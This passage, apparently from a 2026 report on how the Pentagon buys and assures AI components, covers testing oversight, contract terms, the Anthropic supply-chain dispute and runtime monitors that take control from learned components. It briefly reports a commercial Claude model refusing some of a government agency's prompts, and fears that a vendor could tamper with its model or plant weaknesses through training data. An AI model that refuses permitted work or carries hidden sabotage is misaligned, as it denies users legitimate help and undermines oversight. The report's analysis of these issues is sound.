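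For learned components, the fast track may matter most. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more middle-tier programs, but that by February 2026 its list included only 15 of about 110. Test office staff told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid some operational testing. A manager who wants to field a vehicle detector quickly might well choose it for legitimate reasons, and there is a good chance the office would never contact them.

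The public can also see less of the testing office's work. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July 2026. In a letter published in August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, asked Hegseth to restore the reports and the staff (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They cited a law, passed after the cuts, that requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its duties. The testing office told GAO that it was analyzing its workload and staffing.

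### Britain's directive

The British Ministry of Defence took a more formal approach in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. A JSP, or joint service publication, normally has one part that defence organizations must follow and another that offers guidance. The first part of JSP 936, published in November 2024, is mandatory and covers AI from planning through to disposal. It puts a senior officer in each major defence organization in charge of responsible AI, so project teams know whom to take problems to.

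American practice is more of a patchwork. MIL-STD-882E and the AI test manual set firm duties, but the Responsible AI efforts took the form of a plan. Courtney notes that the best American guide to buying AI, which the Air Force wrote with MIT, is only an informal guidebook that program offices follow inconsistently. A single directive makes it harder for a busy office to treat assurance as optional, but it doesn't supply testers. The American services also named their Responsible AI leads early, yet the central office still had vacant posts and the council stopped meeting.

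### The dispute over speed

In the January strategy, Hegseth listed testing, evaluation and certification among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate, along with obstacles to data sharing, contracting and hiring. Officials are to weigh risks "as if we were at war". The Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement not set by statute.

There is a good case for this approach. Courtney reports that the services routinely take three to six months or longer to authorize software on their networks. Commercial laboratories may release a better model in that time, so troops could always be using an old one, and a longer approval does not in itself make a model safer. Some of the delay also adds no new knowledge. If the Air Force certifies a model that predicts faults in aircraft engines and the Navy wants to adapt it for ship turbines, the Navy's testers do not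 even have to read the Air Force's evidence. The Army may need a new authorization to move a model from its office network to the field.

Developers can also learn things from a system's use that they cannot learn from tests. A detector that a few crews try on real flights will encounter dust, odd angles and unfamiliar trucks that testers did not think to photograph. The strategy calls for feedback from users "within days not years". The board's power is also limited, because it cannot waive the operational tests that the law requires for major programs.

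Kane and Chaudhry support removing many of the barriers, but they say the Pentagon has not expanded its evaluation staff, facilities or legal capacity to match its larger pool of suppliers. On May 1, 2026, it raised the number of companies that may supply advanced models to its most secret networks from one to eight. Like Steckler, they expect troops to work around models they do not trust. To show how unreliable advanced models can be, they cite a benchmark on which leading models gave invented answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. That benchmark dates from April 2025, so it is weak evidence about the error rates of the models the Pentagon buys now. Each new model still needs to be measured, because an officer cannot tell from a better average score which targets the model will get wrong.

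Under the strategy, Hegseth ordered the seven Pace-Setting Projects to hold first demonstrations within six months, by July 9, 2026. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed the deadline and made no statement about the projects' status. If waivable rules had been the main obstacle, the projects should have moved quickly once the board could remove them. The delay is only a hint that the shortage lies elsewhere, perhaps in people and data, because ordinary technical trouble would explain it just as well. GAO's view of testing as a canary also suggests that rules are not the main obstacle. If programs are late because their designs are immature, cutting the tests would get systems to the troops sooner, but with their faults still undiscovered.

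Much of the disagreement is about which tests the board waives. Letting the Navy rely on the Air Force's engine results only avoids repeating a test, but if a targeting assistant skips its only test on independent data, the official who accepts the risk has to sign with less evidence. The published strategy does not require the board to record what a waived test would have looked for, or who accepts the risk of not running it. A short written record of both would take very little time.

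The under secretary for research and engineering, who runs the board, also receives the projects' monthly reports on speed and sets policy for developmental testing. Since August 2025 the under secretary has also supervised the CDAO, which previously reported to the deputy secretary. Nobody in that chain is responsible for defending a test that delays a popular project, though an official with all these duties may know better than anyone which tests are worth keeping. The operational test office used to be better placed to defend such tests from outside.

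### A demand for both

President Trump asked for both speed and assurance in NSPM-11, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise*, a memorandum signed on June 5, 2026. The memorandum orders agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay" and to remove unnecessary barriers. It also makes assurance one of four pillars of policy and requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

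The memorandum defines each term. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions, which for the vehicle detector means meeting its target within the operating domain. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behavior toward a set of objectives, which suits a general-purpose model better than a network that only draws boxes. Robustness is the hardest to satisfy because it means maintaining "a level of performance" even outside the intended operating conditions, and no tester can test every condition outside the operating domain. A program manager can make the requirement workable by listing a few such conditions that are likely to occur, such as dust thicker than the specification allows, and stating how far the detector's performance may drop in each.

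The memorandum directs no money to assurance, as Kane and Chaudhry complain, but their claim that it names no office for the work needs qualifying. It requires the secretary of war, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the director of national intelligence to submit standard TEVV methods and write a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance within 120 days. It does not specify who will apply the methods to each system, or with what staff. Kane and Chaudhry also attribute a one-month deadline for deploying new models to the memorandum, but that rule comes from the January strategy and does not appear in the memorandum's published text.

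The methods were due to two White House officials by October 3, 2026. The officials review them before any publication, and parts may remain classified, so the lack of a public document would not prove that an agency missed the deadline. The planned AI test range is less definite. The president asked for it as one item in a roadmap on computing resources, due by September 3, and made it depend on money from Congress. The memorandum sets no opening date, so a program manager should not schedule tests at the range until it has a site and a budget.

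Congress has set a slower timetable. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 gave the secretary until June 2026 to establish a team from across the department, which must write a common framework for assessing AI models. Courtney puts the framework's deadline at June 2027 and considers that too late for projects already underway.

Courtney proposes matching the length of the process to the danger of the use. An office chatbot would go through automated checks in 72 hours. A tool for analysts or mechanics that one service had already certified would get a 15-day review before another service used it. Weapons, targeting and other safety-critical uses would need a full assurance case, with no fixed deadline. Since many uses are in the first two groups, this would provide most of the speed the strategy calls for and free scarce testers for the third. The proposal depends on sorting uses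 correctly, and a service under pressure to deploy will be tempted to describe a targeting assistant as a tool for analysts. Courtney gives no cost estimate and expects the services to resist a joint board that could overrule their testers. The board would also need staff from the services' test organizations.

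## Writing the requirement, the data plan and the contract

What testers can learn about the vehicle detector depends largely on documents that the program office signs before training begins. If the requirement specifies only "95 percent accuracy", the contractor can meet it with a detector that helicopter crews would not want. If the contract leaves the training photographs with the contractor, the government cannot hire anyone else to retrain the detector when it fails.

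### Turning a need into a requirement

Helicopter crews want a warning if there is a vehicle where they are about to land. To make this need testable, the office first defines the operating domain as conditions a tester can reproduce. It might specify heights from 50 to 500 feet, day and night, visibility down to 200 meters in dust, two named cameras, and vehicles at least half in view. "Desert conditions" would be too vague, because two testers could disagree about which photographs qualify. The office should also list likely conditions it has left out, such as snow, so that a squadron sent to Norway knows the requirement does not cover them.

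The office then defines success. Contractors usually score detectors image by image, but a crew needs the detector to work on each landing. As in Pai's taxiing example, a detector can score well per image and still miss the same truck in every image of one approach. The requirement should therefore score detectors by the vehicles they find on landing sites, and count a vehicle as found only if the warning comes early enough for the pilot to climb away.

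Missed vehicles and false alarms need separate limits. If 1 in 1,000 objects on the ground were an armored vehicle, a drone crew's detector that never flagged anything would be 99.9 percent accurate but would miss every armored vehicle.

### When most alarms are wrong

Suppose instead that the detector finds 95 percent of the armored vehicles and falsely flags 1 percent of other objects. If 100,000 objects include 100 armored vehicles, the detector correctly flags 95 of them and falsely flags 999 of the other 99,900 objects. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, or about 9 percent, are right.

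share of alarms that are right = (0.95 × 0.001) ÷ (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.087

Finding every target would barely raise the share of alarms that are right, because the wrong alarms come from the far larger number of ordinary objects. To make half of the alarms right, the contractor would have to cut the false-flag rate from 1 percent to just under 0.1 percent. For nine in ten to be right, the rate would have to be about 0.01 percent.

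The same detector looks excellent on a test set in which half the objects are armored vehicles, because 99 percent of its alarms there are right. The requirement should therefore state how common targets will be in use. It should also limit false alarms per flight hour, which a crew can weigh against its other work. If the camera passes over 2,000 objects an hour, a false-flag rate of 1 percent produces a false alarm every three minutes.

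Developers can trade misses for false alarms by changing the confidence score at which the detector draws a box. Suppose a stricter setting finds 80 percent of the targets and falsely flags 0.1 percent of other objects. Among the same 100,000 objects, it misses 20 targets instead of 5 but raises about 100 false alarms instead of 999. The looser setting is better only if one miss is at least 60 times as bad as one false alarm. That could easily be true over a landing site, where a miss can kill the crew and a false alarm means a second pass. But in a search for targets, a false alarm may lead to a strike on a farmer. If the office doesn't decide how many false alarms one miss is worth for each use, the contractor's programmers will decide by default.

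### Performance by condition, and when unsure

An average detection rate can hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose 90 percent of the test photographs show clear air, where the detector finds 98 percent of vehicles, and 10 percent show dust, where it finds 68 percent. The average is 95 percent, but a unit that flies in dust half the time will find only 83 percent.

The office can prevent this by setting a minimum for each important condition, such as dust, darkness, region and vehicle type. It can't cover every combination, because each one needs its own test images. Separate minimums are most useful for conditions in which an error would do the most harm and conditions that an enemy can create, such as smoke.

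The requirement also has to specify what the detector displays when it cannot make a reliable assessment. A screen without boxes could mean that the site is clear or that the camera has no usable view of the ground. The office can require a "cannot assess" message for the second case and cap how often it appears within the operating domain, since a detector could otherwise avoid errors by showing the message every time. If the screen shows confidence scores, the office can require them to match results, so that about nine in ten boxes marked "90 percent" are right. Testers have to check this with a realistic share of targets, because scores that are accurate on a range full of armored vehicles will be far too high over farmland, where targets are rare.

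### The data plan

The training images are the lowest level of the detector's specification, so the office has to plan them as carefully as the written requirement. For every condition with its own minimum, the office should state in the plan who will collect the training images and who will separately collect the test images, which the contractor must not see.

Labels also need rules. A short manual can specify whether a pickup with a mounted gun counts as an armored vehicle. Two people can then label the same sample of photographs independently, and the office can set a limit on how often they disagree.

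Even a low rate of labeling errors badly distorts test results when targets are rare. If labelers wrongly mark 1 in 1,000 ordinary objects as armored vehicles, they add about 100 false targets to the 100 real ones in the earlier example. A perfect detector would then appear to miss half of the targets. A program that pays for labels by the thousand without checking their quality may end up with a test that no accurate detector can pass.

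### What the contract has to secure

The government has no automatic right to most of what it needs to test and maintain a learned component, so the office has to write those rights into the contract, preferably while several companies are still competing for it.

| Term | What it allows the government to do |
|---|---|
| Rights to use, copy and change the training and test data, with their labels | Check what the training covered, and hire another company to retrain the model |
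| A labeling standard, with a limit on errors | Reject bad labels before they spoil the training or the test |
| Records of origin for each release: data version, training settings, model weights, outside components and installed settings | Trace a failure to its cause, and return to the last good version |
| Access for independent testers to the exact version that troops will use | Measure performance without relying on the contractor's figures |
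| Advance notice of every change, with the contractor's own test results | Decide which tests to repeat before the change reaches troops |
| Retraining terms: who can order it, the price, the deadline and the tests a new version must pass | Fix a failing model without negotiating from a weak position |

Records of origin matter even when the contractor appears to have done all the work, because the detector may be built on a network that somebody else trained. Faults in that network, or a weakness that an attacker planted through its training data, can end up in the finished system.

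Strict terms may also drive companies away. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) reports on a survey and interviews of decision-makers at AI companies. These decision-makers found the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contracts, and preferred negotiated, flexible terms to fixed requirements. An office can offer much of that flexibility by specifying the evidence a contractor must supply and leaving the design open. The contractor could then change the network every month, provided that each version came with its records and passed the government's test. Data rights are harder to agree on, because a company that built its business on a private collection of photographs will charge a lot for the rights or refuse to sell them. The office may have to accept a right to inspect that collection,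 and full rights only to the data that the government paid for.

### Do the Pentagon's rules ask for these terms?

Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether official guidance would lead a program office to plan for such things. They studied only the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, one of six routes through the purchasing system that the Pentagon introduced in 2020. The Pentagon has directed programs that are mostly software to use the pathway. In the planning phase, a team writes strategies for acquisition, testing, cybersecurity and support in service. In the execution phase, it builds, tests and releases software in short cycles.

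They invented a program called Targeting AI, borrowing its main features from real efforts such as Maven. Its software combines camera images, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets to a human operator, and it runs on local computers where radio links are poor. For comparison, they also invented a conventional program, a flight planner that works out fuel-efficient routes from aircraft data, airspace restrictions and weather. Both programs had to produce the same planning documents, so a gap that appeared only for Targeting AI would probably come from the AI and not from vague rules in general.

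Lugo and Davis took each program through five episodes, chosen from ten candidates: obtaining and labeling data, designing tests, securing each release and recording its origin, planning for updates, and arranging human oversight. They rated guidance "explicit" if it directly imposed a duty, assigned a role, set a trigger or specified what a document must contain. They rated it "partial" if it was relevant but too general to apply in a repeatable way, and "absent" if they found nothing useful.

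| Concern | Rating for Targeting AI | What the guidance covers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and data rights | Partial | Protecting data and planning early for rights | Origin of data, labeling quality, dataset versions, data needed for retraining |
| Testing | Explicit | Performance criteria for variable behavior, across operating conditions | Full inclusion of this advice in the core testing rules |
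| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | Security throughout the program, supply-chain checks | A record linking each release to its data, model, software and settings |
| Support in service | Partial | Monitoring and control of updates | Ways to detect drift, triggers for retraining and renewed approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | Principles on accountability and limits of use | A required document or review to check that operators can override the system |

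No concern was rated absent. For the flight planner, Lugo and Davis judged the existing guidance generally sufficient in all five episodes. Weather data, for example, already has an owner and an update schedule, both of which the program would have to create for a set of labeled targets.

The main weakness they found is that the AI guidance is scattered. They list 20 documents that a program office may need, some only advisory. Even the explicit rating for testing depends on separate guidance from the CDAO. A team that overlooks that guidance may write tests suited to ordinary software.

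M-25-22, a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, raised the score for support in service. According to Lugo and Davis, it gives agencies a basis for contract terms on independent evaluation, agency control of test data, return to an earlier version, and standards for new versions. A targeting program may not be able to rely on it, because in NSPM-11 the White House cites a companion budget-office memorandum as a rule for systems outside national security. The program manager can still write the same terms into the contract.

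Lugo and Davis propose adding an AI sub-path to the existing pathway, which now has one sub-path for applications and another for software embedded in equipment. Programs on the new sub-path would add an annex on training and evaluation data to their data strategy. Their support plans would state what triggers retraining, a return to an earlier version, or a new approval. The sub-path would also require records of origin and arrangements for human oversight. This reform would take few resources and would help offices that don't know what to ask for, but it wouldn't give them staff who can judge the quality of a data annex.

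The study is a careful reading of rules and includes no real program, contract or call for bids, so it is not evidence about what program offices do. A skilled office may already write the missing terms, and a hurried one may ignore explicit guidance. Of the two researchers, only the one with acquisition experience assigned the ratings, so nobody knows whether another expert would agree. They also chose episodes where AI was likely to strain the rules, which makes it less surprising that the flight planner did better. They collected the documents in November 2025, before the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy and NSPM-11.

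### Terms for general-purpose models

An office that buys a commercial general-purpose model can't expect everything in the first table. The vendor trained the model before the contract, sells it to many customers, and is unlikely to hand over the training data. The buyer can still negotiate for a fixed version, notice of changes and access for testers. The public argument in 2026, however, was mostly about who decides how the military may use a model, and who can change it or switch it off.

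In the January strategy, Secretary Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The language prevents a vendor from forbidding a use that the law allows. It helps assurance in one respect, because testers can try the model on any lawful task, including weapons tasks, without breaching the vendor's policy. Program managers also need not worry that, once the system is in service, the vendor will interpret a restriction more broadly than they do.

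But a model can still fail at a lawful use. The clause provides no evidence of performance, and it removes a limit that may have reflected what the developer knew about the model's weaknesses. The buyer itself then has to define the limits of the operating domain. To use the developer's knowledge without giving the developer a veto, the buyer can require the vendor to disclose known failures, test results and the uses for which it considers the model unready.

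The White House's NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which a mission depends, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* calls this a ban on "kill switches". Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, such as for test and evaluation, and must report each one to two White House officials within 30 days.

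The ban on unapproved changes helps assurance, because a vendor that quietly updates a model replaces the one the testers examined. But approval means little if nobody in the program office can judge the change. The rule also slows repairs, since a vendor that finds a dangerous fault cannot fix it until an official agrees. The contract therefore needs an emergency procedure, with a named official and a short list of tests to repeat.

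The White House wants vendors to be unable to interfere, which goes further than a promise not to. If the model runs on the vendor's computers, the vendor can always turn it off, and a contract clause only gives the government grounds for complaint afterward. To meet the rule in full, the government would need a copy of the model on computers it controls. The vendor would then no longer see how the model behaves in use and would learn of failures only if the government reported them.

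Neither arrangement deals with behavior that the vendor trained into the model before delivery. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this and that nothing suggested malice. An office could catch ordinary refusals by running typical mission requests before acceptance, but a behavior that appears only in rare circumstances would be much harder to find.

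### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute over these terms began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, since March 2025, and the two sides were discussing putting Claude on the GenAI.mil service. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two restrictions, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses, and it refused.

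According to the District Court's order, Anthropic held that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. It argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. The company also said that giving up its limits on Claude's use would contradict its values, so better test results might not have ended the dispute.

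The Pentagon held that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use what they buy. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, said the military needed full access to any model built into its sensitive systems. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor's power to withhold or alter critical technology can be dangerous even if the vendor intends no sabotage.

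On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply chain risk, which lets the government exclude a supplier that might expose it to spying or sabotage. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that in March the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

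The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts, with opposite results. On August 27, the District Court in California ruled for the company on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had misused one of the laws, but noted that the department remained free to choose another vendor. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other law. The majority found that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing national security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

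The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and barring its use in defense work. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear it.

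The District Court found that Anthropic's two restrictions were purely contractual, that the company could not enforce them technically, and that it could not directly see how the department used Claude. The restrictions therefore had no direct effect on Claude's behavior, and testers would have got the same results without them. They could still have caused trouble for a program near the boundary, such as a munition that loses its radio link and follows the vehicle detector's boxes. That might or might not count as lethal autonomous warfare, and a program manager would want the question settled before paying for tests.

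The fear of sabotage is a harder problem because a vendor with no access to a fielded model can still alter the next version it delivers. The government first suggested that Anthropic could access deployed systems through a back door, but later dropped the claim. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Neomi Rao, one of the appeals judges, also called the model "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, saw no evidence of malice.

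If every large model is a black box, excluding one company improves assurance only when there is a specific reason to expect that company to tamper with its model. The buyer has to test each new version from every vendor anyway, and should keep using the old version until the new one passes.

A program that replaces a vendor's model also has to repeat its tests. If a targeting assistant passed with Claude, that result does not carry over to another model, even if the screens and the instructions to the model stay the same. A program that owns its test cases and scoring software can run them on the new model immediately, but one that relied on the vendor's evaluations has to start again, and 180 days may not be enough.

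## Designing the system to tolerate the model's errors

Good data and a strict contract will reduce the vehicle detector's errors but not eliminate them, so engineers have to design the rest of the system to keep an error from becoming an accident in most cases. They can compare the detector's output with a second source of information. They can monitor the aircraft and take control from the learned component before it does something dangerous. They can keep the component out of the conditions and decisions in which its errors would do the most harm. Many systems combine these methods.

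### Redundancy and common causes

Suppose a helicopter has two channels for finding vehicles on a landing site, a camera with a neural network and a radar with its own software. Each misses one vehicle in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same vehicle only once in a million.

But just as dust can hide a truck from both the camera and the crew, a storm can blind both sensors. Engineers can allow for such common causes by splitting each channel's failures into those that are its own and those it shares. If a tenth of them are shared, then

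chance that both fail = 0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001

This is about one in 10,000, or 100 times the rate for independent channels. Nearly all of it comes from the first term, so adding a third channel barely helps if the common cause disables that one too.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two channels both fail | Three channels all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
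| 1 percent | about 1 in 91,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 10 percent | about 1 in 9,900 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Channels can fail together even without a shared fault, because some situations are hard for both. Suppose each channel misses 5 percent of vehicles in heavy dust and 0.05 percent otherwise, and 1 landing in 100 has heavy dust. Each channel then misses about one vehicle in 1,000 overall. Even if their misses are independent within each condition, both channels miss the same vehicle about once in 40,000, which is 25 times the rate obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates.

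Adding a second, redundant channel also makes one kind of error more common, and which kind depends on the rule for combining the two. Over a landing site, a system might reasonably warn the crew if either channel detects a vehicle. But if each raises a false alarm at 1 percent of empty sites, the pair will do so at nearly 2 percent. Before a strike, the system might reasonably require both channels to identify an armored vehicle. If each identifies 95 percent of the real ones, both will identify only about 90 percent. A majority vote among three channels can reduce both kinds of error, but the third channel adds weight, cost and power demand.

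### Why similar models fail together

Aviation uses redundancy mainly to protect against broken hardware. Several computers may run the same software so that if one fails, the others keep working. This practice assumes that careful development has removed the dangerous software errors. AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020), a study by an aerospace research institute whose members include Airbus, Boeing and the FAA, warns that this assumption may not hold for learned components. Two copies of one network make the same mistake on the same image, so every learned error is a common-cause failure.

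Training a second network helps, but often less than a designer might hope. If both teams start from the same public photographs, their training sets will lack the same rare vehicles. The teams may also build on the same pretrained network or use labels with the same mistakes. A truck half in shadow is also hard for almost any camera-based model to recognize.

Experiments have found shared failures even when teams worked separately. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested 27 conventional programs that students had written independently to one specification, running each on a million test cases. Several programs failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) found that learned image classifiers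 built for ImageNet also agreed with one another much more than their accuracy alone could explain.

Language models also tend to make the same errors as one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. A designer who treated agreement as confirmation would accept all of those shared errors. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, so buying a second targeting assistant from another vendor gives only limited protection.

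The team has to measure the common-cause share for its own pair of vehicle detectors, because none of these results provides it. To do so, the team collects cases in which the camera fails and counts how many of them the radar fails in too. If the camera fails once in 1,000 cases, the team would need about 100,000 test cases to collect 100 camera failures. If the radar also missed ten of those 100 vehicles, the share would be about 10 percent, though the estimate would be rough with so few joint failures.

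Using channels that work on different physical principles is generally safer. The National Academies suggest adding radar or lidar, which measures distance with a laser, because they can perform well when camera-based recognition fails. But different sensors also measure different things, so a radar may confirm that a truck-sized object is on the landing site without showing whether it is civilian or military.

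### A monitor with a simple fallback

A runtime monitor checks whether the aircraft is approaching a limit, such as a minimum height, and if so hands control to a simpler program that engineers have verified by conventional means. It doesn't need its own interpretation of the camera images. The current aviation standard for this approach is F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which the international standards body ASTM wrote with uncrewed aircraft in mind. One appendix contains a worked example of a machine-learning autopilot.

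In the standard's design, four conventional parts surround the learned component. An input manager checks the sensor data for consistency. A safety monitor compares the aircraft's behavior with a threshold. If the aircraft crosses the threshold, a switch disconnects the learned component and connects a recovery function, which might level the wings and climb. The monitor may return control to the learned component once its behavior is acceptable again. The four parts must meet the development standard that the safety assessment sets, but the learned component does not. Its developer can therefore update it after certification with less rework.

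This arrangement shifts much of the burden of proof from the network to the monitor and fallback. Suppose a network would break a limit once in 100 flight hours, and the hazard analysis allows 10⁻⁷ such events per hour. The monitor and fallback can then fail in at most one of every 100,000 interventions. AVSI therefore wants engineers to build them as rigorously as other safety-critical avionics. They also need some protection from failed sensors, since a monitor with a faulty altimeter may not detect danger before the aircraft hits the ground.

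The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches the limit. If an aircraft is sinking at 100 meters a second and the fallback needs two seconds to take effect, the aircraft will lose 200 meters before it starts to pull up. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a wingman that is still at a permitted distance from its leader but closing too fast to avoid a collision. The monitor therefore has to predict whether the fallback would still work if it started now.

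Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, turned that prediction into a gradual takeover. Their software repeatedly simulates the fallback maneuver, in this case a level 180-degree turn, and finds the smallest safety margin, h, that the aircraft would have during it. It then blends the pilot's command with the fallback's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command, where λ = e^(−k × max(0, h))

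Engineers choose k, which sets how close to the limit the takeover begins. Far from any limit, h is large and λ is nearly zero, so the pilot has almost full control. When h reaches zero, λ equals one and the fallback has full control.

In September 2024, the team tested the software on a modified F-16 in 14 scenarios over five flights, while a pilot tried to break the limits. The software kept the aircraft within its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet. In a separate test with a 4 g limit, the aircraft went over by fractions of a g because it took a moment to respond to the corrected command. A designer can allow for this by setting the limit a little lower. The flights are only indirect evidence about learned components, because the software was supervising a person, and a network might change its commands faster or more erratically.

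A monitor reduces performance whenever it intervenes unnecessarily. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that recovery controllers are easier to design because they only have to be safe, but that they generally do the task badly or not at all. A drone that turned back at every gust, for example, would be very safe but useless. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, describe existing designs as overly cautious but say they can still, in principle, allow safety violations.

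The prediction is only as good as its model of the aircraft, and Singletary and colleagues treat the aircraft as a single point and ignore wind. The fallback may also not be safe everywhere, since a turn away from a forbidden zone could lead toward another aircraft. Several monitors may trigger at once and command conflicting maneuvers. The standard handles part of this by defining coverage as the conditions in which both a monitor and a recovery function work. Outside those conditions, this method does not protect the aircraft.

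### Ground-collision avoidance

The best-known success of this design, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), has no learned component. It protects fighter pilots who lose consciousness in hard turns, become disoriented or concentrate too long on a target. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot. The ASTM standard also uses Auto GCAS as an example, and in its terms the pilot is the part whose behavior nobody can guarantee.

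The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, gives 12 saves and 13 pilots. The two counts may date from different times. Popular Science reports that two of the pilots saved had passed out in F-16s over Nevada, about six months apart, and would almost certainly have died without the system.

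Flying into the ground accounts for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths. The laboratory, which helped develop Auto GCAS, estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of these crashes, but its actual saves are more convincing evidence. The F-35 has had the system since 2019, and the US Navy is preparing to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

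Terrain suits this approach unusually well because it does not move, so a stored map can show where it is, and the same maneuver works almost every time. Pilots also fly low on purpose, so the system has to wait until a crash is close or they would stop tolerating it.

### Learned pilots on the X-62A

Singletary and colleagues ran their tests on the X-62A, also called VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16. The U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School uses it to fly experimental control software, including agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trial and error in simulation. The aircraft's older safeguard is a set of "safety trips", which monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot on board. The school had relied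 on this system for decades and left it unchanged when it upgraded the aircraft to run learned models in 2022.

In December 2022, AI agents flew the aircraft in 12 tests against simulated opponents. An official quoted in Edwards AFB's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* said the safety trips let engineers revise an agent after a flight and fly the new version within hours. This supports the standard's promise of quick updates. DefenseScoop reports that the aircraft did not behave exactly as it had in simulation, but that the team had no major problems.

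Within a year of the first installation, the teams had flown 21 tests and progressed to dogfighting a crewed F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to Edwards AFB. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, said in a video that the X-62A never broke human norms for safe flight (reported in Breaking Defense, 2024). The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, told The Air Current that every test had been "low risk", meaning no more dangerous than normal flying in an F-16.

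In April 2026, AI agents flying the X-62 VISTA used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept airborne targets 27 times in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). A parallel program tested stronger rules for keeping agents within user-set limits (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was flying a standard F-16 with an added control kit. The pilot on board can turn off the kit with a switch.

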